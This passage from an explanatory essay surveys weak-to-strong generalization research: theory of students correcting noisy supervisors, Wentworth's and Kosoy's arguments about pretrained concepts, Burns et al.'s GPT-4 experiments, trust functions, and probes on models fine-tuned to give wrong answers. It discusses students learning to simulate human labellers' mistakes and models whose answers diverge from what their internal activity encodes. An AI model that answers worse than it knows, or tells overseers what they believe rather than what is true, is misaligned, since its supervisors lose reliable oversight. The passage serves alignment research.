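Neither limit rules out larger gains in classification, where an answer only has to fall on the right side of a boundary. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) considers teachers whose labels become almost random as the problem grows. Depending on the conditions, the student either classifies almost perfectly or also ends up guessing. In this theory, the student starts with better-suited features than the teacher.

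### Penalties and scarce data

Medvedev and colleagues assume a teacher that has trained as well as it can. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) drops that assumption. Its teacher learns a linear rule from noisy labels, with a penalty on large parameters to discourage it from fitting the noise. If the penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the noise and passes it to the student as systematic error. A student with its own penalty can remove some of that error.

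The best penalty for the teacher equals the variance of the noise multiplied by the number of parameters per training example. With 500 parameters, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.25. If the teacher's penalty is at least this large, the student can never beat the teacher by adding another penalty of the same kind. If the teacher's penalty is smaller, a student with more examples than parameters can always beat the teacher with a small penalty. A student with fewer examples than parameters needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. Any improvement only corrects for the teacher's penalty being too small, which the developer could have avoided by training the teacher with the best penalty.

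Moniri and Hassani also study a student whose penalty is weaker along one direction, as it might be if pretraining had already made the network sensitive to something relevant. If that direction is close enough to the truth, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. In their simulations, a direction only weakly related to the truth gave no gain.

In both cases the student has an advantage over the teacher, either a better penalty or better features. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) removed these advantages. They gave the teacher and student the same features and training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student can still become more accurate than the teacher, but only when the teacher labels neither too few nor too many examples for it.

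The student has fewer labelled examples than parameters, so many parameter settings fit all the labels exactly, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest parameters. With m examples, this solution lies in an m-dimensional part of the full parameter space, and the student loses everything the teacher learned outside that part. The student becomes more accurate than the teacher if the lost part contains more of the teacher's noise than of the truth. With too few examples, it loses too much of the truth, and with enough examples it reproduces the teacher. The range of example counts that helps can split into two separate ranges, depending on how noisy the original labels were and how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions.

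Moniri and Hassani treated this loss of information as a handicap for the student. Zeinalpour and Najafi argue that it can help or hurt, depending on which directions are lost. In a second setting, where the student had more random features than the teacher, they found that whichever was scarcer, features or examples, determined how much error the student filtered out. They also cite work on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

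More labels from the same supervisor, which help a student average out random mistakes, therefore also give it more information about the systematic ones.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) combines a penalty with random features and finds that the student can improve on the teacher by more than a constant factor. With suitable settings, the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's as the models and data grow.

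### Correcting a label from its neighbours

Most of these theories measure error as a distance between numbers. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) instead studies classification into categories and examines which inputs resemble each other. The supervisor in its analysis can be wrong in any fixed pattern and can leave some inputs unlabelled.

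In the main example, the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. Otherwise it gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by giving those two words large weights and ignoring the rest. It then repeats every mistake and has no basis for classifying the reviews the rule left unlabelled.

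A student that represents the meaning of a review may be unable to reproduce the rule's errors without mismatching some of its correct labels. Take a positive review that begins "After a horrible week at work, this film cheered me up." The rule labels it negative. A paraphrase might mention an awful week and an incredible film, and the rule would correctly label that one positive. If the student tends to give paraphrases the same answer, it can't match both labels. When most of the similar reviews have correct labels, the student matches more labels overall by getting the first review right.

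The proof needs two assumptions. One is that the student gives most reviews the same answer as most of their neighbours, which in this experiment are their paraphrases. The other, called expansion, is that correctly and wrongly labelled reviews are neighbours often enough. Roughly, any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right, covering some share of all the correctly labelled ones, must have neighbours that make up at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always agrees with itself on neighbours, the result within each true class is

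student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the proportion of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 10% of them, its error is at most 5% when c is 1. When c is 0.5, the limit is 12.5%, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

Lang and colleagues estimated c for real film reviews by generating paraphrases with language models. Their student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network that represents sentences. The results differed greatly between the two classes.

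| True class of the review | Estimated c | Labels that are wrong | Student wrong on labelled reviews | Student wrong on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more mistakes than the rule on positive ones. (The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.) It also did much better than chance on reviews the rule never labelled. A separate theorem covers these reviews, assuming that they have enough neighbours with correct labels, and enough with wrong ones, for the student's answers to carry over from the labelled reviews in a regular way.

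The estimates of c are rough because the researchers tried only the groups of reviews that arose from repeated training, since checking every possible group would take too long. Still, the classes differ as expected from the theory.

For the koala classifier, the outcome depends on which photographs lie near the toy. If they are other pictures of the same toy, they all have the wrong label and c is close to zero for this mistake. If they include teddy bears and stuffed rabbits that the labellers correctly called "not koala", a student that treats soft toys alike would tend to correct the toy's label. But if they are photographs of real koalas, the student will call the toy a koala even more readily, because the correct labels on the real animals support the mistake.

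### How far the theory reaches

Most of these theorems are about linear models or networks whose features stay fixed, whereas real fine-tuning often changes the features too. Moniri and Hassani's third result partly addresses this. It considers a student that already has a feature too hard for the teacher to learn. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student also learns an easier feature that the teacher has learned, and keeps the hard one. The theorem shows that the student's parameters contain both features, but not that its answers are more accurate. Moniri and Hassani also warn that training for too long on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard feature.

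The theorems also tend to assume that the truth is easy for the student to learn. Charikar and colleagues assume that it is in, or near, the set of functions the student can represent, and early stopping works only if the student learns it faster than the error. Either assumption could be badly wrong when human mistakes are systematic. People often share a mistake because the truth is hard to see, and it may be hard for the student to see too.

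Small models are also an imperfect stand-in for human supervisors. In the theories of random features, the teacher's errors come from having too few random units, so they spread thinly over many directions, most of which the student learns slowly. Yudkowsky assumes that people's errors are regular and compact. A compact error may lie along only a few directions, and if the student learns those quickly, neither its limited features nor stopping training early would filter the error out.

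None of this gives a general reason to expect a network to learn "koala" more easily than "what these labellers call a koala". In each theory, which is easier depends on the features the student has before it trains on the labels. If those features are random, there is no reason to expect the network to group the toy with toys rather than with animals, whereas a pretrained network may already group it with other toys.

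## What pretraining adds

If a network already groups soft toys with other toys and koalas with other animals, its labels only need to indicate which of the things it already distinguishes should be called "koala". A few labels may be enough for that, even if some are wrong.

### A concept that is already there

Wentworth described how this might work for human values in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. He hoped that pretraining would leave a network with a simple internal pattern for human values, perhaps the activity of a few neurons. He also hoped that fine-tuning on labels or feedback about what people want would teach the network to use that pattern.

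Wentworth based this hope on image networks, in which a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, often responds to trees even though nobody designed the networks to do this. He thinks this happens because some concepts are useful to almost any predictor with limited computation. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it captures the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. For example, the exact position of each molecule in a tree has no predictable effect on anything across a field, so a predictor can ignore those positions and keep the concept "tree".

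In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, illustrated how labels can pick out a concept. Suppose someone who doesn't speak your language points at one power outlet and then at another. You would take them to mean power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". Both ideas fit the examples, but the idea of a power outlet was already far more prominent in your mind. And if the person pointed at ten outlets and one patch of bare wall, you would probably assume that they had pointed at the wall by mistake.

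Labels about what people want are always a proxy for what they really want, and Wentworth suggested that bad labels might help. If the labels are noisy enough, human values predict them about as well as a model of the labelling process does. A network that already has a pattern for human values could then score well by using it, and might never learn to model the labellers, even though doing so would score better.

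This requires labels that are good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal how the labellers produce them. Wentworth conceded that there may be no labels that meet both conditions. He also expected most of the objectives that developers use to fail them, because even a little data would be enough to distinguish the proxy from human values. Developers might still succeed by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. But that selects for systems that appear to work, which he considered the most likely way for the plan to fail.

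He put the chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple pattern for human values at about 70%. He gave a 10–20% chance that, if they do, further training would produce a system that acts on it. He put the chance of both at about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run, when AI systems would be designing their successors.

### The window in numbers

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, restated the argument in terms of how many labels a learner needs. Her learner receives a constant stream of observations but only an occasional label. If the rule behind the labels takes many bits to state from scratch, learning it takes many labels. But the rule may be short for a learner that already has a good model of the observations, and then most of what the learner needs comes from the observations. Her version doesn't depend on anything particular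 to neural networks, and she was confident that someone could make it rigorous.

In the earlier example of description length, the concept "koala" took 200 bits to describe. Suppose pretraining has left the network with about 1,000 concepts that the labels might refer to. Picking one takes only 10 bits. A yes-or-no label carries about 0.71 bits if 5% of labels are wrong and the learner can't tell which. An ideal learner could therefore pick out "koala" with about 14 labels, while one that started from scratch would need about 280.

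The same calculations give a rough size for Wentworth's window, the range in which there are enough labels to pick out the concept but too few to make a model of the labelling process the shorter theory. In each row of the table, the labellers mistake the toy for a koala and the toy appears in 5% of photographs.

| The learner | Extra bits to describe the labellers' mistake | Labels needed to pick out "koala" | Labels at which the labelling process wins |
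|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 1,000 | 280 | 3,500 |
| Pretrained | 100 | 14 | 350 |
| Pretrained, and labellers also slip at random 20% of the time | 100 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Pretrained, with the toy as a ready-made concept | 5 | 14 | 17 |

The third row supports Wentworth's idea that bad labels might help. Random errors make the concept harder to pick out, but they hide the labellers' regular mistake even more, so the window widens. The window nearly closes in the last row, because a network that has seen thousands of pictures of the toy has a concept for it, so "koalas, and also that toy" is almost as easy to select as "koalas". The figures are invented, but they show that pretraining lowers both ends of the window and doesn't necessarily widen it.

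Language models may be in a position like the one in the last row. They are pretrained to predict what people write, including what people write when they are mistaken. If a model that does this very well represents human values at all, it probably also represents what various groups of people say about values. If the labels come from one of those groups, the concept of what that group says will fit them better than the concept of human values. Because there are many such concepts, it is also more likely that one of them will fit the labels best.

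Kosoy thought Wentworth was too optimistic. Pretraining can reduce the number of labels a system needs, but not to zero, and the system still needs some assumption about how the labels relate to what people value. If that assumption is wrong, the system can select the wrong concept, no matter how good its concepts are.

Byrnes agreed that different learning systems will share many concepts, though he thought this depends on the systems' inductive biases as well as on the world, and that naturalness is a matter of degree. His main doubt was about "human values". If the phrase means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, he said he couldn't recognise it himself from ten examples. If it means what people usually mean by it, he thought a language model would certainly learn it, but people use the phrase in contradictory ways and often to show off their virtue. He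 wouldn't want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase. He thought 10% was much too high, and that if things went well it would be because people had solved several further problems, such as how to notice when a concept no longer applies in unfamiliar conditions.

In the discussion, Wentworth clarified that he was confident only that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less sure about human values themselves, because they vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. On that view, the koala is an easier case than the one his essay was about. But a natural concept can still have vague boundaries. Two networks that agree about ordinary trees may disagree about saplings, logs and plastic Christmas trees, and a lifelike toy koala is a similar borderline case.

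### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether poor labels can draw out what a pretrained language model already represents. They worked at OpenAI and were concerned about future systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. No such systems existed, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the supervised system.

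The researchers first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled examples it had not been trained on, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also separately fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers to find the best score it could be expected to reach. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

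They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it is trained on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

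There were three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best first move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots.

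The student was more accurate than its supervisor in nearly every setting, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On the language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size. For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered less of the gap in chess but more of it on the language benchmarks. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The reward modelling result is the least encouraging for AI safety, because this was the only one of the three tasks that developers were already using to steer their systems.

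Burns and colleagues found a different remedy for each task. In chess, they used the small model to train a slightly larger one, which then trained a larger one, and so on up to the largest. The student's accuracy then kept rising with its size instead of levelling off. This helped only slightly with the language benchmarks and not at all with reward modelling.

For reward modelling, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Because the student gained without seeing more preferences, the result fits the idea that labels work better when the relevant concept is already prominent in the model. However, some of the replies came from people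 or stronger models, so the text may have contained hints about what a good reply looks like.

A prompting experiment gives more direct evidence that labels can select a concept the model already has instead of teaching it. The prompt contained five correctly answered examples, and the models were not fine-tuned. Small models did badly, but on many of the language tasks the largest did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on a whole dataset of correct answers. Five yes-or-no answers carry at most five bits, far too few to teach a model ethics or common sense. The results were worse when the five answers came from the weak supervisor, but the largest models still did at least as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

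### Letting the student disagree

The remedy on the language benchmarks was an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even where the supervisor disagrees.

Suppose the supervisor gives a photograph a 60% probability of showing a koala, and the student gives it 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student towards 60%, which would change its answer to "koala". A simple version of the extra term treats the student's current answer, "not koala", as a second label. If both labels have equal weight, the loss is lowest at a probability of 30%, so the student keeps its answer. If the supervisor were certain, the loss would be lowest at 50%, and the student would keep its answer only if that answer had more than half the weight.

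With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small, which would make sense if small students' own predictions are less reliable. The method reinforces whichever answers the student favoured before the labels had much effect. If pretraining had made the koala network likely to classify the toy as a koala, the confidence loss would strengthen that mistake.

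### Which mistakes the students copied

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still copy most of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, the student that scored 72% on yes-or-no questions had a supervisor that scored 60%. If the student matched 95% of the supervisor's correct labels, those matches account for 57% of all questions. The other 15% that the student got right must be questions the supervisor got wrong. The supervisor got 40% wrong, so the student would have corrected 15 of every 40 mistakes and copied the other 25.

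The student also agrees with the supervisor on 82% of questions. The supervisor is right on only 60%, so a student that copied none of its mistakes could agree with it on at most 60%. Agreement above the supervisor's own accuracy is therefore a sign of copying. Burns and colleagues often found such agreement after ordinary fine-tuning, in all three kinds of task. The confidence loss reduced it, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the truth more often than the labels it was trained on.

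The student also copied its supervisor more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment rather than training to the end would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points. Using the supervisor's own labels to choose when to stop, which doesn't require correct answers, gave only about a third of that gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which extends the theory of misfit, likewise concludes that developers should avoid training a strong model for too long on weak labels.

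Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. The theory of misfit might suggest the opposite, because a larger network can represent more of those mistakes, but it won't necessarily learn them from a limited number of examples. The intended concept may require only a short addition to what a large pretrained model already represents, while the particular confusions of a much smaller network may require a long one. The researchers expected ordinary fine-tuning on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their finding therefore applies to students still inside the window, and does not show that larger students never leave it.

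In other experiments, the supervisors made different kinds of artificial errors. Students improved on their supervisors more when the errors were hard to imitate. When the errors were easy to imitate, the confidence loss could still help.

### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

Because the results depend on the kind of error, Burns and colleagues warned that theirs might be too optimistic about human supervisors. Their students had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, so they had no learned representation of what a small model would answer. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so training them on human labels might produce human simulators. In the koala example, the experiment resembles the second row of the table, with 100 extra bits, and human supervision may resemble the last row.

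They also warned that pretraining may have made the tasks artificially easy. The models' training text was written by people, who can answer most of the benchmark questions, and it probably contained some of the same questions in another form. It also included chess games, but only those played by fairly strong players. A system that exceeds human ability will have learned some things from sources other than human writing, and no text will contain examples of people stating them.

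"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reports an experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a much better network that had learned from images without any labels. The student still became considerably more accurate than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't require pretraining data that contains the answers. But the experiment didn't address the warning about imitating human mistakes, since AlexNet's mistakes aren't human ones either.

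The researchers suggested checking whether the results hold when the supervisors are people who know much less than the model, such as eight- or nine-year-olds. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) comes closer to this by using small language models and people who had too little time to do the task well as supervisors. It also covers both stages in which people usually supervise a language model. In the first, they write examples of good answers, and the model trains to imitate them. In the second, they compare pairs of the model's answers, and the model trains to produce the kind they prefer.

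Imitating unreliable demonstrations still worked to some extent. But direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on comparisons, brought no further improvement when the comparisons were also unreliable. The proposed alternative uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations. When a comparison favours a model's answer over the human demonstration, developers replace the demonstration with that answer, then retrain the model on the revised set. This gave better results than DPO in mathematics, coding and following instructions safely.

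A hurried person's slip is easy to correct by comparing answers, because a model that has learned from many demonstrations will often produce a better answer, and the person comparing the two may notice. But if the people comparing labels also mistake the toy for a koala, they will keep the wrong label, and they may replace a correct label from a demonstrator who happened to get it right.

### Deciding which labels to believe

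Developers can also leave out doubtful labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network, the trust function, to estimate whether each of a weak model's answers is correct. Its input is the weak model's internal activity at the end of the answer, rather than the text of the question or answer. That activity may show signs of a mistake that the text does not. Developers then train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

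The trust function has to learn from examples with known correct answers, but these examples can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and used it to choose labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. With a small Qwen3 model as the supervisor, about 98% of the labels the trust function selected were correct, though the supervisor was right only about half the time.

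The table shows average accuracy on the five datasets for the largest student in each of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. The number of labels is the same in every column.

| | Supervisor | Student before fine-tuning | After unfiltered weak labels | After trusted weak labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
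| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

In five of eight supervisor-student pairs, training on the trusted labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels, and in one pair it gave better results.

These figures also show a weakness in PGR. The OLMo student trained on unfiltered labels has a PGR of 83%, but it had already recovered 81% of the gap before it saw any of the labels, because it started out so much better than its supervisor. The unfiltered labels added only about two percentage points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's own starting point. By that measure, the unfiltered labels gave 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have given, and the trusted ones gave 96%. A high PGR therefore shows that weak labels didn't reduce a capable model to its supervisor's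 level, but it doesn't show that the labels improved the model.

In mathematics, the supervisor solved only about 4% of problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. A student with 8 billion parameters improved from 18.9% to 26.6% when trained on trusted labels, and to 27.4% when trained on correct ones. But it also reached 26.0% when trained on an unfiltered sample of the supervisor's labels, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing which labels to trust.

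If a trust function discarded every photograph of the toy, the koala network would classify the toy using what it had learned in pretraining. However, the method uses the supervisor's internal activity, which is easy to record in a small language model but not in a person. Developers could train a similar filter on other signs, such as how long a labeller hesitated, but a labeller who is sure that the toy is a koala may not hesitate. The correctly labelled examples used to train the filter would also have to include some on which the labeller makes the relevant kind of mistake. In experiments, trust functions worked on new datasets in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

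### Training without outside labels

If a model has already learned the concept in pretraining, developers might not need a supervisor's labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on labels it generated itself, chosen to be consistent with one another, in the hope that true answers are more consistent than false ones. A labeller's mistakes can't enter through these labels, but mistakes in the pretraining text remain.

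Consistency can't determine which concept the labels should follow, though. Photographs can be labelled consistently as animals or toys, or as indoor or outdoor scenes. If the network represents the scene more prominently than the animal, a search for consistent labels may produce the indoor and outdoor labels.

In 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how often such methods fail in conditions that developers are likely to face. They used a related method in place of Wen and colleagues' own, because it needs less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy. In this method, a model labels some examples, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in the prompt. They also tested probes that look for a consistent true-or-false pattern in the model's internal activity, and probes trained on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that these would also work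 on harder ones.

The first set of tests used data with a feature more prominent than the truth. In a set of school mathematics problems, some solutions agreed with an opinion the user had expressed, but this agreement was unrelated to whether they were correct. Every method became less accurate. An inconspicuous feature, the tense of a sentence, barely reduced accuracy. In a collection of statements by politicians, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, although the question in the prompt was clearly whether they were factually correct.

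Another difficulty is that the cases developers most want to find are often rare. The researchers tested whether the methods ranked malicious sequences of computer commands as more suspicious than harmless ones. The methods without labels did badly when half the training sequences were malicious, partly because they responded to features such as length, and they often did worse when only 1% were malicious, or none. On the mathematics problems, however, several methods did as well with almost no correct solutions in the training set as with an even mixture.

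The last tests included questions with no factual answer. A good method should be confident about arithmetic and uncertain about contested political values, but many methods were at least as confident about the political questions. The method that repeatedly relabels its own examples ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Its labels were perfectly consistent, and nothing in the procedure could have shown that they were no longer related to truth.

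Canavan and colleagues tried to fix the methods by combining several probes, and by using easy labelled questions to choose between the patterns a method had found. Both helped in some tests, but no method did well in all of them. The results aren't direct evidence against Burns and colleagues' approach, because Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, not fine-tuning. Some of the data were also artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics.

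The easy questions play the same role as the power outlets in Byrnes's example. They can rule out political leaning as the intended concept if some true statements come from each side. But, like the simple scenes in the vault example, they can't distinguish "true" from "what people believe" if people answer them all correctly.

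## Whether accurate knowledge survives when the output follows the labels

A network that groups the soft toy with other toys may lose this more accurate grouping when it learns to call the toy a koala. Whether it does depends on what training does to an internal pattern that no longer affects the answer.

### What the label loss leaves alone

Let f be the strength of the koala network's "plush" pattern on a photograph. Let w be the weight that carries this pattern to the raw score for "koala", and v any parameter whose only role is to help produce the pattern. Let y be 1 if the label is "koala" and 0 if it is not. The slopes of the cross-entropy loss are then

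∂L/∂v = (p − y) × w × ∂f/∂v

∂L/∂w = (p − y) × f

When w is zero, the first slope is also zero, so fitting the labels does not change an unused pattern. The second slope can still be nonzero, so training can reconnect the pattern if that would help the network predict the labels.

The pattern is more at risk before the network disconnects it. At first w is negative, because plush counts against "koala". On a photograph of the toy, p is low but the label is "koala", so a gradient step moves w towards zero and also makes the pattern respond less to the toy. How much of the pattern is lost depends on which change happens faster. But if the labellers are right about teddy bears, w may stay negative and those labels may preserve the pattern, because it still helps with teddy bears and the network can learn a separate exception for the one toy.

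### Weight decay and shared weights

Many training programs also use weight decay, a steady shrinking of every weight. In the common "decoupled" form, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ in addition to the gradient step, where η is again the step size, or learning rate, and λ is the strength of the decay. A weight that receives no gradient therefore keeps this share of its size after t steps:

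(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ e^(−ηλt)

With a weight decay strength of 0.1, 99% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which would be a plausible fine-tuning run. After 100,000 steps at 0.001, which is closer to pretraining, less than 0.01% remains. So weight decay alone would barely affect an unused pattern during a short fine-tuning run, but could erase it during a long run at a higher learning rate.

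The calculation leaves out several things. Learning rates usually change during training. A pattern that passes through several layers fades faster than any single weight, because the shrinkage compounds across layers. But many networks rescale their activity at each layer, which can undo some of the shrinkage, and a probe can often detect a faint pattern.

The largest omission is that few weights serve only one pattern. The weights that detect plush probably also help detect fur, and training on the labels may change them to improve the answer about fur. That would also change the plush pattern, by an amount that depends on how much the two patterns overlap.

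Most of the fine-tuning experiments below used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. Weight decay can't shrink a frozen weight, although the correction can still change what the network computes. These experiments may therefore overstate how well knowledge survives training that changes every weight.

### The accurate theory as part of a model of the mistakes

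A network that predicts a mostly correct supervisor has to get most of the answers right. The shortest way to predict the supervisor may be to work out the correct answer and then change it where the supervisor tends to be wrong. In the description-length example, the model of the labelling process contained the accurate theory of koalas in this way.

Some mistakes are defined in terms of the truth. In one experiment by Mallen and colleagues, the wrong labels come from a rule that marks a sum as correct only if its answer is the true total with the first digit raised by one. The rule accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. A model can hardly follow this rule without working out 68 or something equivalent.

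A model can learn to reproduce other mistakes without learning the truth. In another of their tasks, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The wrong labels depend only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", which a model can check without understanding either sentence. A single crude rule can also cover both the right and the wrong cases. "Anything grey with round ears" fits both the koalas and the toy, so a model using that rule doesn't need to tell them apart. The human simulator in the vault example doesn't require the truth either.

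Pretraining may itself reward a model for representing truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that true sentences tend to appear near other true sentences, so a model can better predict what comes next if it tracks whether a text has been accurate so far. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, false sentences earlier in a text affected the model's later predictions. A linear classifier also separated true from false statements of one kind with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. But fine-tuning on short questions and labels doesn't necessarily still reward this tracking.

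### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models to test whether knowledge remains readable when a model gives wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight pretrained language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake, such as the rule about the first digit, when it contained "Bob".

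The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity in Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The probes' output would match Bob's mistakes if they had detected only what the model was about to answer, but would still match the right answers if they had detected a pattern for the truth that doesn't depend on the name.

The results depended on the layer. Early layers contained little information about the answer. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly still matched the truth, while probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performed close to its best on the kind of example it was trained on. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions.

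They measured how much of a performance gap a probe recovered, much as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The gap ran from the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts to that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of it. When they trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best method still recovered 75%. Its area under the curve (AUC) on that test was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

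The results don't show that probes do better where Bob's rule requires the truth. They should do better there if knowledge survives because the mistake is built on top of it. In the harder test, the best method recovered between 49% and 88% of the gap on the five arithmetic tasks, 86% on the task with negation words, and 92% on one where Bob judges a review by whether it contains positive words. It recovered only 40% on science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage.

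One likely reason is that every model was also trained on Alice's correct answers. Accurate knowledge still lowered the loss on those examples, so training favoured keeping it whatever Bob's rule was. In the koala network's training data, by contrast, every label for the toy is wrong.

The type of fine-tuning made a modest difference. In the harder test, the best method recovered 76% of the gap after LoRA and 69% after training that changed every weight. Both figures exclude the largest model, which was left out to save computation.

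### Training on false answers alone

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, removed Alice and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, only on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the most extreme.

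The fine-tuned models' written answers to new questions were about as wrong as their training data. But when the researchers gave them a correct and a wrong answer as multiple-choice options, the models still assigned the correct one a higher probability. Some accurate knowledge had therefore survived training that never rewarded it, and it could still affect the models' output in a different format.

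A truthfulness probe indicated that less of the same model's accurate knowledge had survived than the previous measure suggested. As the training answers became more wrong, the probe became worse at separating answers of that kind from correct ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time, using twelve recent events about which the original model strongly preferred the true account. They generated two sets of false answers for each event. For the first set, they instructed the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to that model a world where the falsehood was true, along with its consequences. They then fine-tuned on only the questions and answers, with these instructions removed.

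After the model was trained on the coherent story, the probe scored the false statement as truer than the true one for most of the events. Training on the bare assertions left more of the original belief in place. This suggests that a mistaken label alone may leave the koala network's better grouping intact, while the same label supported by captions about the toy's diet and habitat might replace that grouping.

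Among models trained on the bare assertions, those whose probes still favoured the truth also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency between a model's output and its internal representations causes this, but a correlation across twelve facts can't establish the cause. They used LoRA for all their fine-tuning, so the experiments also don't show what would happen if training could change every weight.

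A probe can also succeed on such models without detecting any accurate knowledge that survived. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, but this shows only that the training changed the activations. Fine-tuning with LoRA itself changed them strongly, whatever the content of the data, and the pattern the probes found became nearly useless on reworded questions.

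### Ordinary models that answer worse than they could

Researchers have also looked for unused knowledge in models that nobody trained to give wrong answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some internal measure ranks answers more accurately than any measure based on the model's output probabilities. Across three language models, the internal measure did better by a relative average of 40%.

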